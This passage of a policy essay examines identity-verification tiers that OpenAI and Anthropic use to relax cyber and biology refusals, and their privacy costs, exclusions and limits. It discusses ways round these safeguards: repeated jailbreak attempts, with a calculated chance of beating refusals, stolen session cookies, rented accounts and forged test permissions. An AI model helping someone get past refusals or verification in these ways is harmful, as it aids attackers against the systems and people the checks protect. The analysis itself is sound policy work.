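Customers send prompts to these models without receiving the weights. The models refuse some requests, and an identity check helps the developer decide which refusals to relax. OpenAI launched Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026 with automated identity verification and announced more tiers in April, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models*. The scheme now has two tiers, *Daybreak Blue* for defensive work such as analysing malware, and *Daybreak Red*, which also covers *penetration testing* (attacking a system with its owner's permission to find weaknesses).

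Individuals can apply only for Blue. OpenAI sets out the following process:

1. The applicant, an adult with a paid plan, registers at least two secure sign-in methods, including a physical hardware key. OpenAI then disables passwords, login codes by email or text message, and ordinary recovery by email.
2. The applicant saves a set of recovery keys and logs in again.
3. The applicant completes identity verification, which includes a government ID check, as Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* reports.
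4. The applicant selects the hardware key to use for Daybreak.
5. OpenAI decides whether to grant access. Completing the other steps doesn't guarantee approval.

The hardware key must attest to its model at registration, so a passkey on a phone or in a password manager doesn't qualify. OpenAI also prevents its support staff from resetting a password or adding a sign-in method, so an impostor can't get into an account by persuading them to do so. A user who starts recovery with a saved recovery key has to wait 48 hours, and one who loses every sign-in method and recovery key may lose the account permanently.

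For organisations, Persona, an identity verification company, checks the business before OpenAI makes its own checks, according to OpenAI's guide *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding*. Staff at organisations with Red access must log in through their employer's single sign-on system. For GPT-6 Cyber, a specialised model that needs separate approval, OpenAI by default accepts API requests only from approved network addresses, so a thief who copied an API key would also have to send requests through the customer's network. However, the guide doesn't require hardware keys, so an organisation's access may be only as secure as its employees' ordinary login.

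OpenAI also uses these tiers for Astra, a more dangerous model. On 1 September, it announced that Astra had reached OpenAI's "Critical" level for cybersecurity, meaning the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human guidance at each step. OpenAI planned to release Astra widely but give only a small group of testers access to its most advanced cyber functions. The group included the US government and companies in the trusted-access scheme, according to Fortune (2026), but OpenAI declined to name the organisations.

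Blue customers were supposed to follow, but at the end of November they still got Astra's standard safeguards unless they worked in an organisation with Red approval, according to OpenAI. An individual outside such an organisation therefore couldn't use those functions, even after passing every check.

### Anthropic's three cyber tiers

Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* offers three levels of access to its Claude models, including Mythos 5.2:

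| | Defense | Red Team | Specialized |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical work | Malware analysis, incident response | Penetration testing, writing exploits | Authorised attacks on critical systems, such as power grids |
| Who may apply | Individuals and organisations | Organisations | Organisations |
| Default limit on users | None | 75 | 25 |
| Who reviews the application | Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic, with the US government |
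| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks | None |

Applicants need a physical government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. Organisations also supply their legal name, address and registration number. Persona collects and holds the images, according to Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude*. Anthropic doesn't accept mobile driver's licences, so it has to check images of cards even when an applicant has a signed credential.

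A passport shows who an applicant is but not whether they test security systems professionally. For Red Team access, a testing firm can show a professional accreditation or public credit for finding a software flaw. A smaller firm without either must have been registered for at least a year, employ two certified testers, and supply a client reference or a redacted report. These requirements are probably more useful than another selfie check because an attacker would need months to create a convincing fake firm.

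Applicants must also declare that they have certain security controls. Defense access currently requires multi-factor authentication and new API keys every seven days, so a stolen key couldn't work for three weeks as METR's did. From 15 December 2026, Anthropic will require phishing-resistant authentication and stop accepting API keys at this tier. For the higher tiers, organisations must also declare that they run background checks and control the devices their staff use. Anthropic enforces some of the rules itself. For example, all of an organisation's workspaces on the developer platform lose access if it exceeds its user limit.

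### Biology access

OpenAI and Anthropic rely more on institutions when they relax safeguards for biology. OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* requires applicants to show who they are, where they work and that they have authority to apply. The research must also fit the institution's mission. The institution declares that it has a way to report misconduct, controls on insiders and a named person who oversees access. It must notify OpenAI of suspected misuse within 24 hours.

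OpenAI has a separate model family for biology, GPT-Rosalind, with a Discovery tier for everyday research and a Research tier for frontier work. University laboratories have their own application route, but only in the United States, according to OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research*. Researchers can apply for advanced capabilities through Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program, according to the company's *Claude Mythos 5.2*. Anthropic says it has also worked with the US government on biologists' access to its Mythos models.

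### What the companies don't disclose

OpenAI doesn't describe the "internal eligibility and suitability checks" it runs after Persona's checks. OpenAI's support staff can't overrule a failed verification or explain which checks led to it. Withholding these details makes the system harder to game, but it also prevents honest applicants from finding and correcting mistakes.

Anthropic is more open about its criteria. It considers whether a government could force an organisation to hand over its access, and is more cautious about applicants that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers. It doesn't explain how it weighs these factors.

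In the guides to their cyber schemes, neither company reports how many people applied, how many it rejected or how many approved accounts turned out to be malicious. Outsiders therefore cannot calculate an error rate like the one the US government measured for selfie checks.

### The case for checking customers

Identity checks can deter some misuse because an approved customer has something to lose. The contract in OpenAI's *Prašyti patikimos prieigos kibernetiniam saugumui*, the Lithuanian version of its application form, makes a customer responsible for everything done with its credentials. If those credentials are used to breach the terms and someone else suffers a loss, the customer must cover OpenAI's costs, without the usual cap on liability. This liability should worry an established testing firm, but not a criminal using a stolen passport.

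Identity checks also help companies trace misuse. Forrester's *OpenAI Requires Identity Verification For Access To Its Latest Models* argues that companies need to link real identities to dangerous prompts that get past a model's safeguards. A name is of little use to an investigator without a record of what the person asked, so Anthropic generally requires cyber customers to let it retain their data, though it exempts some organisations.

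The third benefit is revocation, which matters most against people who keep trying. In OpenAI's tests, Astra refused 91.5% of requests that used tricks to get forbidden cyber help. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, someone who made 20 attempts would get past the model's own refusals with probability

$$1 - 0.915^{20} \approx 0.83$$

Real attempts aren't independent, and OpenAI has other safeguards beyond the model itself. Still, a developer that can recognise a banned person can stop them after three attempts instead of letting them start again with a new email address.

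Identity checks also benefit legitimate users. Without them, a developer has to apply the same refusals to a hospital's security team and an anonymous stranger, so it either helps attackers or obstructs defenders. An imperfect check may be better than either.

### Verified customers who do harm

A verified account can still be stolen or rented out. Hardware keys make theft harder, but a thief can copy the session cookie after the user logs in. Both companies prohibit customers from giving outsiders access without approval, but an account holder can break the contract and rent out the account anyway. The rising underground price of AI accounts suggests demand, although the figures don't separate verified accounts from ordinary ones.

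Misuse by an account's rightful owner is harder to prevent. A penetration tester and a criminal hacker may ask the model for the same exploit, and the difference is whether the owner of the target system agreed. Anthropic asks in-house red teams to confirm that someone with authority approves each test in advance, but an identity check can't reveal a forged permission letter. OpenAI acknowledges in its Lithuanian form that its measures won't prevent every possible misuse.

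The companies mainly reply that identity checks are only one layer of protection. Approved users face fewer refusals, but monitoring and usage rules still apply. OpenAI also refuses a wider range of requests from accounts it considers higher risk. Anthropic lets approved security firms use Claude for clients, but clients of a managed service see only finished work that staff have reviewed. This restriction is sensible because it stops the firm from forwarding strangers' prompts to the model.

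### Wrongful refusals and excluded researchers

The clearest evidence of error comes from OpenAI, which found a technical fault in its verification process, removed access from the affected Blue accounts and told their owners to reapply. It apologised and called the fault its own error, but didn't disclose what had gone wrong or how many accounts were involved, and didn't guarantee that people would get their access back.

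In *Trusted Access for Cyber Failed Verification after Persona verification*, a user on OpenAI's forum reports passing Persona's check and then learning that their identity "couldn't be verified" or their account was ineligible. Another forum post, *ID Verified, Then Locked Out by OpenAI*, describes a similar experience with access to advanced models in August 2025. These posts show that people can pass the document check and still be refused access, but they don't show that OpenAI was wrong to refuse them.

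Independent researchers can't apply for Daybreak Red or Anthropic's two higher tiers, however skilled they are. Daybreak isn't available in every region. Anthropic doesn't accept digital IDs, which excludes people who have no other valid ID, and a testing firm founded six months ago may have to wait. Some of the people best at finding flaws work alone, so these rules could exclude useful defenders along with attackers.

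Anthropic replies that independent researchers can get Defense access, usually within days, and that ordinary models already help with much security work. This is convincing for someone fixing their own code, but less convincing for someone who must prove that a flaw is exploitable before a vendor will repair it. Better general safeguards could reduce the need for approval. Anthropic cut the number of biology questions blocked on its Fable 5 model by about 85%, according to The Next Web's *‘Access versus catastrophe’*, without checking users' identities.

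### Privacy risks from identity data

Persona checks identities for both OpenAI and Anthropic, so a serious breach there could expose customers of both. In February 2026, security researchers reported that Persona had left its source code exposed on a server authorised for government use, according to Dataconomy. Exposed code doesn't in itself reveal customers' passports, but it could help attackers look for weaknesses. The researchers also alleged that Persona sends customer data to US federal agencies, according to DL News' *OpenAI KYC provider accused of sharing users’ crypto addresses with federal agencies*.

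Anthropic says it uses verification data only to confirm identity and meet legal and safety obligations, and never to train models. It can view the images through Persona when it reviews an appeal, but doesn't keep its own copies. This avoids creating a second collection of passports that could leak, though Persona still holds one. According to Persona, OpenAI had earlier decided that demanding government ID from every user would be excessive. Limiting checks to dangerous functions puts far fewer people's documents at risk, and it seems the better policy as long as the ordinary model is safe enough for unverified users.

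### Models that need no account

None of these checks applies to *open-weight* models, whose developers publish the weights for anyone to download. A user can run such a model on a private computer, train away its refusals and leave no record with the developer. The developer can't revoke access because it can't retrieve the copies.

Carlson recognised part of this problem in 2019, conceding that there may be no solution for weapons and malicious software if the means are already available. A licence can restrict access to a new technology but can't take back one already in circulation.

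The best reply is that identity checks give defenders time to prepare. Suppose a hosted model can find a class of software flaws nine months before any open-weight model can. If only verified defenders can use it during those months, they can repair many of the flaws before attackers get the same ability. Anthropic followed this approach in April 2026 with Project Glasswing, which gave a small group of organisations early access to Claude Mythos Preview (Anthropic, *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*, 2026). The benefit depends on how quickly defenders install repairs. It is also weaker for biology, because new vaccines take much longer than software updates.

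### Private approval, state licences and customer identification

The companies' schemes resemble Carlson's market licences more than state licences. A private company sets the conditions, approves applicants and can withdraw access at its discretion. The schemes use no distributed ledger, and no group of signatories votes on who gets access.

Carlson's worry about corruptible central authorities applies to private licensing too, because a company that issues licences also earns money from the people it admits. OpenAI regards defensive cybersecurity as a critical source of revenue. A market also gives attackers several chances. If five developers offer equally dangerous models and each independently accepts a given impostor with probability 0.05, the chance that at least one does is

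$$1 - 0.95^5 \approx 0.23$$

A single state licence could apply one standard and give rejected applicants a right of appeal. But the government could also use it to exclude its critics, and one corrupt official could give someone access to every model.

The United States already mixes the two approaches. In 2026, it imposed a weekslong export ban on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 over cybersecurity concerns, according to ERP Today's *life sciences AI*. After the ban ended, Mythos 5 remained available only to approved US organisations. Anthropic has since opened newer Mythos models to verified individuals, but the government still helps review applications for the top cyber tier.

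"Know your customer" rules require a company to establish who its customers are but, unlike licensing, don't require the state to approve each one. Banks have long had such duties. China's 2023 rules on synthetic media require providers to verify users' real identities, for example through a phone or identity card number. In January 2024, the US Commerce Department proposed making cloud companies identify foreign customers and report those training certain large AI models. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess risks and protect the models against theft, but doesn't require them to identify every customer. Limiting access to vetted users is one possible safeguard listed in the EU's voluntary code of practice.

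A legal duty to identify customers would stop developers from competing by dropping identity checks, but an impostor refused by one developer could still try the others. Developers could share lists of people they have refused, though one company's mistake might then block an honest researcher from every model.
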